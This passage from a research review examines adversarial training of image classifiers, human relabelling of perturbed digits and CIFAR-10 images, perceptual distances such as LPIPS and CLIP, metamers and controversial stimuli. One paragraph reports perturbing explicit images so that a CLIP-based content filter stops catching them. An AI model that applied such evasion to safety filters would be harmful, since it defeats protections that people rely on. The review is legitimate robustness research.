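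| Change allowed | Digits that people relabelled | Standard model gave the new label | Adversarially trained model | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Both robust models did worse than the standard one in every row. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled images at that budget. The model percentages are based on few images, since people relabelled only 21 of 100 digits at 0.3, but the differences are large.

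The automated search also missed many possible changes. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. At the 0.4 limit, people relabelled 88% of the hand-altered digits, compared with 37% of those altered by the automated search.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not help. One MNIST model was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even when the change makes people see a different digit.

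### Why a larger budget makes this error more common

For each image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different category. If the training budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model may still misclassify $x$ after a change that exceeds the budget but doesn't alter the category people see. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that fully meets the training goal must misclassify at least one changed version of $x$, because it keeps the original label where people see a different category. A larger budget exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for more images, and the more completely a model achieves robustness at that budget, the more of these errors it makes.

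Tramèr and colleagues checked this by training a series of models with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets matched the new labels people gave the altered images less often. Even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than a standard model, although people would rarely relabel a digit after so small a change. Training thus makes models too invariant to changes larger than the budget, even though it adds little robustness to such changes. For example, a model trained at 0.3 has little robustness at 0.4.

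Such a model can still score well on ordinary test images, which the researchers explain with a simplified example. Suppose people label images by the sign of feature A, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. In the training images, feature B is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as A. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of A but not of B. Adversarial training at that budget therefore favours B, and a model that uses only B has high ordinary and robust accuracy. It fails only on images where A and B have opposite signs, which are rare in the dataset. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the role of B for the digit 8. It predicts 8s fairly well within the dataset and is hard to change, but it presumably doesn't help much to identify 8s in general.

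Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training attack made models agree with people more often, because it stopped them from relying on some of these accidental features. Models trained this way with large budgets still did worse than a standard model.

The MNIST budgets are far larger than those used for photographs. A change of 0.3 is 77 grey levels, compared with 4 for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand such large changes. Their experiments show how the error arises, but not how common it is at ordinary budgets.

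### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The best evidence at an ordinary budget comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. To estimate how far robust accuracy can rise, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ remains. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. For perfectly realistic images, the remaining loss gives the ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier.

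The remaining loss could come from the attacked images, the training method, or the one family of networks in the study, so the researchers examined the images. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, classified all 2,629 and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

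An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. Some of these clearly show a different kind of animal, and most of the rest show no clear object.

People gave the original label on about 64% of the 2,629 images. The researchers assumed that people would be right on the other 7,371 images in the test set, which puts estimated human accuracy on the full set at 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

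These estimates are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and three raters are too few to show how much viewers differ. The attack targeted one network, so attacks on other networks would affect different images. Nobody checked whether people would still give the 7,371 images their original labels, so assuming they would may overstate human accuracy. The assumption could also overstate the network's accuracy, because the study left out any images on which people would have changed their answer and the network had not.

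Some of people's errors on the attacked images come from the original pictures rather than the attack. People's accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies an accuracy of 85% to 89% on the unaltered ones. About a third of their errors might therefore have happened anyway, because some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. Dropping invalid images thus removes some pictures that were already ambiguous before the attack.

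The researchers propose removing the 727 invalid images. This raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human score rises partly because the researchers used the same people's answers to choose which images to keep. The network still scores about 17 points below people, as it did before. Invalid images therefore explain why 100% is out of reach on this benchmark, but not why networks do worse than people.

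A fixed list of excluded images also soon goes out of date, because attacks on new networks will produce different invalid images that someone has to check. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can produce invalid images too, and the network then learns from a label that no longer fits the image.

### Must every classifier be fragile?

Dai and Gifford (2021) go further in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, arguing that no classifier, network or human, can withstand small changes to images. They consider all images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels, and any class that contains at most half of these images. For any positive number $c$, they prove that less than a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class can keep their label under every change to $2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$ pixel values.

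For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, setting $c$ to 1.63 makes the share 1% and the number of values 634. So more than 99% of the images in the class can be moved out of it by changing at most 634 of their 150,528 values. Another of their theorems implies that, for ordinary 8-bit images, more than 99% of the class lies within an L2 distance of 6.3 of an image outside it. That distance is roughly twice the usual training budget and amounts to an average change of about 4 grey levels per value.

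The reason is that in a space with many dimensions, most of any large set lies close to its edge. For example, suppose images contain only black and white pixels, and a classifier labels an image "bright" if more than half its pixels are white. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If we pick images at random, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of 112, so over 99% of images lie within about 300 pixels of an even split. Recolouring about 300 pixels, or 0.6% of the image, can therefore change the label for nearly all of them. Dai and Gifford prove that no classifier can be much more robust than one based on total brightness.

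To apply this to human vision, they imagine a person in a room who either labels each image on a monitor or leaves it unlabeled, with a memory that ensures the same image always gets the same answer. They assume that at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label. The theorem then covers the class of labeled images, so a small change can remove the label from most of them. They connect this to line drawings, which convey an object with few pixels, and show that a thin outline of a parachute is easy to see on top of a photograph or pure noise. They concede that such a drawing can still have a large L2 norm.

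The theorem counts all possible images equally, and photographs are a vanishingly small fraction of them. Most images that a person could label are presumably static with barely enough structure to suggest an object, so it is unsurprising that a small perturbation changes their label. Every photograph ever taken could belong to the 1% that the theorem leaves out. Earlier bounds did address natural images, but they depend on a particular mathematical model of those images. Dai and Gifford avoid that dependence by covering all images, but for the same reason their result implies little about photographs.

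They also conclude, more modestly, that a system aligned with human vision should respond to the small changes that people respond to. The example of the pineapple replacing the goldfinch supports this conclusion without the theorem.

### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Researchers can choose a better measure of distance instead of a better pixel budget. One widely used measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes two images through an image classifier and compares the activity they produce in its internal layers. The original version weights that activity to match human judgements in the BAPPS dataset. For this dataset, people saw a reference image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference.

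Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, put LPIPS in place of the norm in adversarial training. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's normalised internal activity for image $x$, the attacker may now use any image $\tilde{x}$ for which

$$\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The study used the LPIPS image distance without the weights learned from human judgements, so people's responses served only to test it. Online participants saw an original and a perturbed image for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people said "different". This is a close match across attacks, but the averages don't show how well LPIPS works for individual images.

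The researchers then trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them against five attacks: L2 perturbations, L-infinity perturbations, JPEG-style distortions, small spatial warps and colour changes. In the table, a network passes "all five" on an image only if every attack fails. The last column shows results for an attack that searches within an LPIPS budget.

| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity attack | All five attacks | Attack within LPIPS |
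|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity budget | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 budget | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS budget | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training within LPIPS gave by far the best protection against the five attacks together, although it had used none of them. Attacks that people notice equally often can have very different pixel norms, but their LPIPS distances are similar, so one LPIPS budget covers them all. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and the network was still far from robust within the LPIPS budget, as the 2.4% in the last column shows.

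This approach targets changes that people cannot see, which is a stricter standard than labelling requires. The participants never said what the images showed, so the study doesn't show whether images within a larger LPIPS budget would keep their category.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which attackers can also fool. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 BAPPS examples where all five human judges had chosen the same distorted image as closer to the reference. They perturbed that image until the distance measure ranked it as farther away. With changes of at most about 4 grey levels, they reversed 78% of the judgements that LPIPS had originally got right. Changing a single pixel reversed 82%. They checked by eye that people would not notice the changes, but did not collect new human judgements.

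Plain L2 distance was much more robust, with 24% of its correct judgements reversed, but it agreed with people on only 80% of the original examples, compared with 92% for LPIPS. A newer measure called DISTS agreed with people on 91% and had 21% of its correct judgements reversed, though changing one pixel still reversed its judgement 67% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to make the distance robust by adversarial training, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) did for LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compared R-LPIPS with several newer measures, including DreamSim, which combines three networks and learns from human judgements, and LipSim, which limits how fast the distance can change as pixels change. It also tested distances from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, before and after adversarial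 training. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people on NIGHTS, a set of similarity judgements about objects and scenes. The attack could change the reference image by up to 4 grey levels.

| Distance | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| CLIP, standard | 87.2% | 0.0% |
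| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% |

The adversarially trained CLIP was not trained on human similarity judgements, yet it agreed with people more often than standard CLIP even without an attack, which is unusual for adversarial training. But the improvement is less complete than the table suggests, because on BAPPS, which tests finer distortions, its agreement fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under attack. The attacks also used pixel-norm limits, so the evidence for replacing pixel norms still depends on them.

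Distances that are too large and distances that are too small affect adversarial training differently. If an invisible change produces a large distance, as in Ghildyal and Liu's attack, the training only leaves out some images that look unchanged. If two pictures that look different to people have a small distance, the training teaches the model to give both the same label. Croce and colleagues produced the second error in a filter for explicit images, which gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. They perturbed explicit pictures by up to 8 grey levels to reduce their distance to harmless ones. The share the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with standard CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with a version adversarially trained to preserve CLIP's original responses.

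Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use a neural network. For a photograph $x$ and a change $\delta$, they measure how far $\delta$ moves $x$ toward each training photograph $\tilde{x}$ of another class. The change counts as dangerous if it goes more than halfway to any of them. Large random noise can pass because it doesn't point toward any particular photograph. On the 150 corruptions, this measure separated harmless changes from changes of class about as well as DreamSim, without using human judgements.

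However, the measure would probably miss the pineapple. Typical photographs are about 130 apart in L2 distance, and a change of 19 can go halfway to another photograph only if the two are less than 38 apart. The measure detects changes that turn the whole picture into another one, but a person may care only about the part that contains the object.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is perfect if it places every image closer to all images of the same human category than to any image of another category. With such a distance, one could classify any new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, which would already solve the problem the distance was meant to help with.

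Adversarial training can work with an imperfect distance, as long as people would still give every image within the budget its original label. To test whether a perceptual distance meets that condition, researchers would have to run the strongest attacks within its budget and ask people to name what they see, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

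## Do robust models end up with human invariances?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore some of the changes that people ignore. To share human invariances, the network would also have to respond to the changes that people notice. A network that labels every image "dog" ignores everything people ignore, and no perturbation can change its answer, but it also ignores every change people notice. Most evidence that robust models resemble people concerns small changes to photographs, while the evidence against this comes largely from images very unlike photographs.

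### Evidence for a resemblance

Perturbations made with robust networks change what people report and steer monkeys' visual neurons better than those made with standard networks. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training also brought CLIP's similarity measure closer to people's judgements. These results would be surprising if robust networks relied on features that mean nothing to people.

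Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) built encoding models from existing scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. These models use a weighted sum of a trained network's features to predict how strongly a small patch of brain responds to a picture. Models built on 14 networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well in brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes.

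The models differed much more when the researchers perturbed the photographs with an L2 budget of 5. With one standard network, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its normal range. Predictions from robust versions of ResNet-50 changed much less. Perturbations computed on one standard model had little effect on the others, while those computed on robust models transferred somewhat better.

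The researchers then increased the budget until each model's prediction had shifted by the same amount. Robust models needed larger changes, but these were interpretable. Raising the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, and raising that of the scene area turned people into parts of the background. For standard models, changes too faint to interpret produced the same shift.

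Guo and colleagues altered the firing of macaque IT sites with perturbations that people could not detect. This casts doubt on McNeal and Ratan Murty's view that stability itself is a sign that a model is closer to the brain, because they expect the brain not to respond to changes that people can't see. A brain scan averages over a great many neurons, though, and might not register such effects. The robust models' meaningful-looking changes are therefore better evidence of closeness to the brain than the models' stability is.

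In all this work, researchers start from a photograph and look for the changes a model is most sensitive to. The results show that robust models and people share some important features, but they provide little evidence about which differences a model ignores.

### How to make a model metamer

Researchers can find out which image differences a network is insensitive to by building a model metamer, a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image does. The term comes from colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye.

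Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for many layers of many networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The procedure for a photograph of a bear is as follows.

1. Pass the photograph through the network and record the activity $A$ of every unit in the chosen layer.
2. Start a second image as random noise, pass it through the same network and record its activity $A'$.
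3. Compute the mismatch, $\|A-A'\| / \|A\|$.
4. Change the pixels of the second image slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the network itself alone.
5. Repeat the measurement and the adjustment 24,000 times.
6. Keep the result only if its activity matches the photograph's far better than in a million randomly chosen pairs of pictures, and if the network gives both images the same label.

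These networks only pass information forward, so two images that match in one layer also match in every later layer. Any visible difference between the metamer and the bear image is therefore something the network has discarded by the layer where they match. If people discard the same things when they recognise objects, they should still see a bear in the metamer.

Feather and colleagues asked people only to name the object in each image, not to judge whether the two images looked identical, because a classifier has no need to preserve details such as a bear's exact position, even though people would notice if the bear moved. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask and then 16 icons to choose from, so someone guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Roughly 20 people took part in each experiment, and they correctly named about 89% or slightly more of the unaltered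 photographs.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself.

### What people recognised at each layer

Metamers from the early layers of standard networks looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The network still confidently classified these images in the original category. Feather and colleagues found this pattern in all ten standard networks in their main comparison, including five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from the final layers of networks trained without category labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognise.

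Adversarial training made late-layer metamers significantly easier to recognise in every version tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit depends on training on worst-case perturbations. The robust networks' late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Choosing among 16 icons also inflates the scores, because a person can often pick the right one from a badly distorted image.

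The team also tested whether metamers from robust networks are easier to recognise merely because they are smoother. They added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels when making metamers for a standard network. People recognised these metamers more often than the unsmoothed ones, but less often than those from a robust network.

More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognition had a rank correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise. That variant smooths its internal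 maps before shrinking them, which prevents false patterns, while the other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex.

### Quirks of a single network

When Feather and colleagues tested each model's metamers on the other models, those models mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 combinations of model and layer, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too. Many of a network's invariances are therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them.

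*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison with 12 other networks as judges, choosing among 12 categories. For metamers from a late layer of a standard ResNet-50, the judges without adversarial training were right 31% of the time and the robust judges 12%, where guessing would give 8%. For metamers from an L2-robust ResNet-50, both groups scored 99%. The late layer was not the network's last, and no people judged these images, so the 99% does not show that the gap with people has closed.

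People might also have idiosyncratic invariances, but Feather and colleagues doubt that these are a general property of recognition systems, because changes to networks' training and architecture reduced them considerably. This reduction is a good reason to think networks can do better, but it doesn't measure how many idiosyncratic invariances people have.

### The search can reverse the verdict

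Many different images can produce the same activity in a network, so the result of a metamer test depends on which of them the search finds. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced a disagreement among earlier studies to this choice. Some of those studies had found that the late layers of standard networks share human invariances, and others had found that they do not. Each had minimised a loss of the form

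$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|}{\|g(x_t)\|}+\lambda R(x)$$

where $g$ is the activity in a layer, $x_t$ is the target photograph, $x$ is the synthetic image and $R$ is an optional extra term with weight $\lambda$. Without $R$, this is the search that Feather and colleagues used. A "human-leaning" $R$ penalises fine grain, which makes the result look more natural. Nanda and colleagues added an "adversarial" $R$, which rewards the image for looking different from the photograph as measured by LPIPS, the perceptual distance based on a network's internal activity.

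They started each search from noise and scored a network by how often the final image was closer to the photograph than to that noise. For most of this work, they measured closeness with LPIPS instead of asking people. The table shows some scores for the last layer before classification, along with each network's robust accuracy.

| Network | No extra term | Human-leaning term | Adversarial term | Robust accuracy |
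|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, standard | 0% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust | 63% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-16, robust | 0% | 41% | 1% | 48% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% | 39% |

The robust ResNet-18 scores 79% with one search and 0% with another. The robust VGG-16, an older convolutional design, has nearly the same robust accuracy but scores 0% where ResNet-18 scores 63%, so the score depends on architecture as well as adversarial training.

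The exact percentages should be given little weight because they varied widely with the version of LPIPS. When people made the same comparison for images from the search without an extra term, the scores were much higher: 96% for the robust ResNet-18, 39% for the robust VGG-16 and 99.5% for the robust ResNet-50. These scores put the networks in much the same order as LPIPS did. But the comparison was easy, because even an image that vaguely resembles the photograph is closer to it than random noise is, so a score of 99.5% is compatible with the weaker recognition that Feather and colleagues found.

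A further problem with the adversarial column is that Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS both to guide the search and to score the result. Ghildyal and Liu showed that changes people would hardly notice can distort LPIPS scores, and Nanda and colleagues did not ask people about these images. Still, their printed examples from the robust ResNet-50 look nothing like the target photographs, so at least some of the failures are real.

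The right search depends on the claim. If a network shares human invariances, people would treat alike all the images it treats alike. One clear counterexample refutes this, and the adversarial search is the most direct way to find one. For comparing networks, however, Nanda and colleagues recommend the search without an extra term, because almost every network scores near zero under the adversarial search. The human-leaning search is the weakest test, since it favors only images that people are likely to find meaningful.

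### Stretching an image as far as the category allows

Tausani and colleagues used another method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, to look for a network's invariances. An image generator trained on natural pictures produces candidates, and over many rounds an evolutionary algorithm favours those that change the activity at one stage of the network as much as possible while keeping the score for the original category nearly the same. The method needs no gradients, so researchers could in principle use it on living neurons.

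Unlike a metamer, which stays close to the photograph in the chosen layer, these images move as far from it as the category score allows. Stretching the pixels themselves produced images at an average L2 distance of 281 from the photograph, about twice the distance between two ImageNet photographs of the same category. This mostly changed brightness and contrast, while stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

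Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories. Overall, they recognised images from an L2-robust ResNet-50 more often than those from a standard one. However, they recognised the robust network's images less often as the stretched layer got deeper, while the standard network's late-layer images were its easiest to recognise, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth. The table of average scores shows a similar pattern for other networks.

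| Stage stretched | Standard network's images, standard judges | Same images, robust judges | L2-robust network's images, standard judges | Same images, robust judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 40% | 22% | 84% | 94% |
| Middle layer | 48% | 26% | 72% | 86% |
| Late layer | 78% | 64% | 72% | 89% |

L2 adversarial training thus seems to help most with simple changes such as lighting, and less with changes such as pose. However, the generator steers the search toward natural-looking pictures, much as Nanda and colleagues' human-leaning term does, so it may hide stranger invariances in both networks. The search also controls only the original category's score, so the network might no longer give the original label if another category's score rises higher.

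The results looked better for a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity perturbations. Other L-infinity-robust networks recognised its images at least as well when the stretching took place in deeper layers. The researchers conclude that this kind of training produces more interpretable invariances than L2 training. But standard networks recognised the images less well, and no people took part. The networks that recognised the images well had the same kind of training as the ResNet-50, so they might have done so because they process images in similar ways.

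### Robust models resemble one another

There is independent evidence that robust models share tendencies that primates lack. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with macaques on ordinary pictures. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of a system's activity that best separated the two. This sum gives each picture a score for how car-like or plane-like it is. They then correlated two systems' scores within each category, so that systems would not count as similar merely because both can tell cars from planes. Two systems are similar if the same cars get unusually plane-like scores in both.

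The recordings came from 100 neurons in each of two macaques, in IT and the earlier visual area V4, while the animals viewed 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The table shows average correlations, corrected for measurement noise.

| Systems compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One macaque with the other | 0.57 |
| Standard networks with macaques | 0.29 |
| Robust networks with macaques | 0.27 |
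| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not bring the networks closer to the monkeys on this measure, but it made them much more like one another. The monkey figures come from only two animals and 200 neurons, and the networks' scores come only from the last layer before classification. The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to mean much, but the data show no sign of the improvement we would expect if adversarial training taught networks the primate solution.

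These results are compatible with the success of robust networks in steering neurons, because steering depends only on small changes to a given picture. Qian and colleagues instead tested whether a model and a monkey find the same whole pictures easy or confusing, which depends on many features at once.

### Images that divide two robust models

A more direct way to compare category boundaries is to find images on which two models disagree and ask people which model is right. These images, called controversial stimuli, are optimised to make the models give different classifications, each with high confidence. At least one model must therefore disagree with people.

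Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced this test for image classifiers in 2020, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to Reznik and colleagues, when a robust network was paired with a standard one, people mostly agreed with the robust network. When both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the optimised images. Such images show that the networks differ from people, but they are a weak test of category boundaries, because a classifier trained to tell dogs from boats never learns how to treat a picture of neither.

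Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. To make one image, they assigned a category to each of two models, say "lion" to the first and "race car" to the second, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log f_1(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log f_2(\text{race car} \mid x).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to those categories, out of ImageNet's thousand. The loss is small only if both probabilities are high. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If the second model's probability for "race car" is instead 0.01, the loss rises to 4.71. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, trying 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds.

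The study used four robust ImageNet models, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two based on self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). All were adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The four models form six pairs, and the eight animal and vehicle categories can be assigned to each pair in 56 ways. The study kept the three most controversial images for each combination of model pair and category assignment, 1,008 in total.

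Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two categories without a time limit and stating their confidence. Every image received ten judgements. Because people sometimes disagreed, no model could match all their answers. The highest agreement a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. Reznik and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it by predicting each participant's answer from the majority answer of the other nine people who judged the same image.

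These predictions were right about 86% of the time, but each model matched people's choices only about half the time on the images designed around it. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the models matched them 45% to 55% of the time.

### Were the images unfair to the models?

One objection is that images built to expose disagreements between models are bound to make models look bad, and this is partly a matter of arithmetic. On each image the two targeted models give opposite answers, so exactly one matches any given human choice. Their agreement rates with humans must therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four models must be 50%. That average would stay the same even if all four models became much more human-like, as long as the search could still find images that divided them.

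Individual models can still score above or below 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from one model's preferences, with about as much disagreement as real people show. That model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers on the images targeting it, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. No model stood out in the real data, so none of the four has boundaries much closer to people's than the others. A finer analysis that accounted for confidence found only weak agreement for the two convolutional models (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1).

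Models that the search did not target give a better estimate of how far robust models are from people. Each of the four models matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's choices on images made to divide the other three. Another seventeen robust models, none targeted by the search, matched 60.7% to 73.2%. These seventeen averaged the 67.3% mentioned earlier, while pairs of participants agreed on 81.3%.

The last figure, 81.3%, is lower than the noise ceiling because it compares one person with another instead of with a majority. If nine people in ten call an image a lion, a model that answers "lion" matches 90% of them, but two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The lower figure is therefore the right standard for judging whether a model could pass as one more participant. The 95% confidence interval for the 17 models' shortfall runs from 11.9 to 16.0 points.

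The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models, because Reznik and colleagues chose images that robust models disagreed about and nobody searched for images that divide people. The 17 further models had learned to resist the same kind of perturbation as the original four, so an image that divides the four could easily divide the others. Pairs of these models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. The 14-point gap probably overstates the difference on everyday photographs, where robust models resemble one another closely, but it does show that robust models disagree on many unusual images that people classify consistently.

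Robust accuracy did not predict which of the 17 models agreed most closely with people. The models' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%, which is wide enough to reveal a strong relationship. The researchers also tested whether model size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under a related attack correlated with either of two measures of agreement with people, and none of the six correlations was significant. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also included no models without adversarial training, so evidence that such training helps at all has to come from other work, such as the earlier experiments with CIFAR-10 networks and metamers.

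### Why robustness near photographs leaves distant boundaries open

Adversarial training constrains a model's outputs only near the training images. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a boat are 130 units apart in L2 distance, which is typical for two natural images. A network trained with a perturbation budget of 3 learns to classify images within 3 units of the first photograph as "dog" and images within 3 units of the second as "boat". Training assigns no label to the 124 units in between, which make up 95% of the straight path from one photograph to the other.

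One network might switch from "dog" to "boat" after 40 units and another after 90. Both would have perfect robust accuracy on these two photographs, but they would label every image between 40 and 90 differently. If people switched at 65, each network would mislabel half of the images in that range. Controversial stimuli come from such regions, where two models can generalize differently from the same training.

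An image has 150,528 pixel values, so a network has far more freedom than a single path suggests. Most directions away from a photograph lead to images that resemble no object, and the training set has no examples to constrain how the network responds to them. Adversarial training makes the network label slightly altered images of bears as bears, but it doesn't stop the network from also treating some distant noise pattern as a bear. Metamers from late layers are often such patterns. A model can therefore become more robust and still keep invariances that humans don't share.

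Training with a larger pixel budget would determine the model's answers over more of the path, but only by extending the original label. That label would eventually cover images that people would label differently, as in the experiments on handwritten digits. Training would need some information about the images in between to place the boundary where people do.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might get this information from their training objective. An ordinary classifier learns only which label fits an image best. A generative classifier learns what images of each category look like, which should lead it to rate noise as an unlikely image of a bear. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's answers to controversial stimuli better than the ordinary classifiers in the comparison. More recent classifiers built from text-to-image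 generators rely on shape much as people do and make similar errors. It is still unknown whether they also place category boundaries where people do on ImageNet-sized images.

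## Does training on human or primate data make models more robust?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but does not fully align them with human perception. Several groups have tried the reverse, using human or primate data to make networks more robust. They have drawn on the structure of early visual areas, recordings from neurons, people's judgements about pictures, and the kinds of change that people tolerate. Most of these methods help somewhat, but often only against blur, noise and other common corruptions, or against attacks much weaker than those used on robustness leaderboards.

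Adding a training task or random noise can change a network's behaviour even if the addition carries no information about vision. A good control therefore removes only the biological content, for example by shuffling the recordings so that each image is paired with the response to a different image.

### Building early vision into a network

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and width. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues built VOneNet, a convolutional network that begins with a fixed, three-step model of V1. The later layers learn from labelled photographs as usual.

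1. Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade toward the edges, measure how well each part of the image matches each stripe pattern. The mix of orientations, widths and sizes follows measurements from macaque neurons.
2. Simple nonlinear rules turn the filter outputs into responses like those of V1 cells. Some of these cells need a stripe in an exact position, while others tolerate small shifts.
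3. The model adds random noise to every response.

The noise imitates the variability of real neurons. In awake monkeys, the variance of the number of spikes that a neuron fires for a picture is about equal to its mean. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the noisy response as

$$z + \frac{\mathcal{N}(0,\,|az+b|)}{a}, \qquad a = 0.35,\; b = 0.07.$$

Here $z$ is the response before noise, $az+b$ is the expected number of spikes in 25 milliseconds, and $\mathcal{N}(0,v)$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance $v$. If $z$ is 10, the expected number of spikes is 3.57, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. On the scale of $z$, the standard deviation is 5.4, more than half the response.

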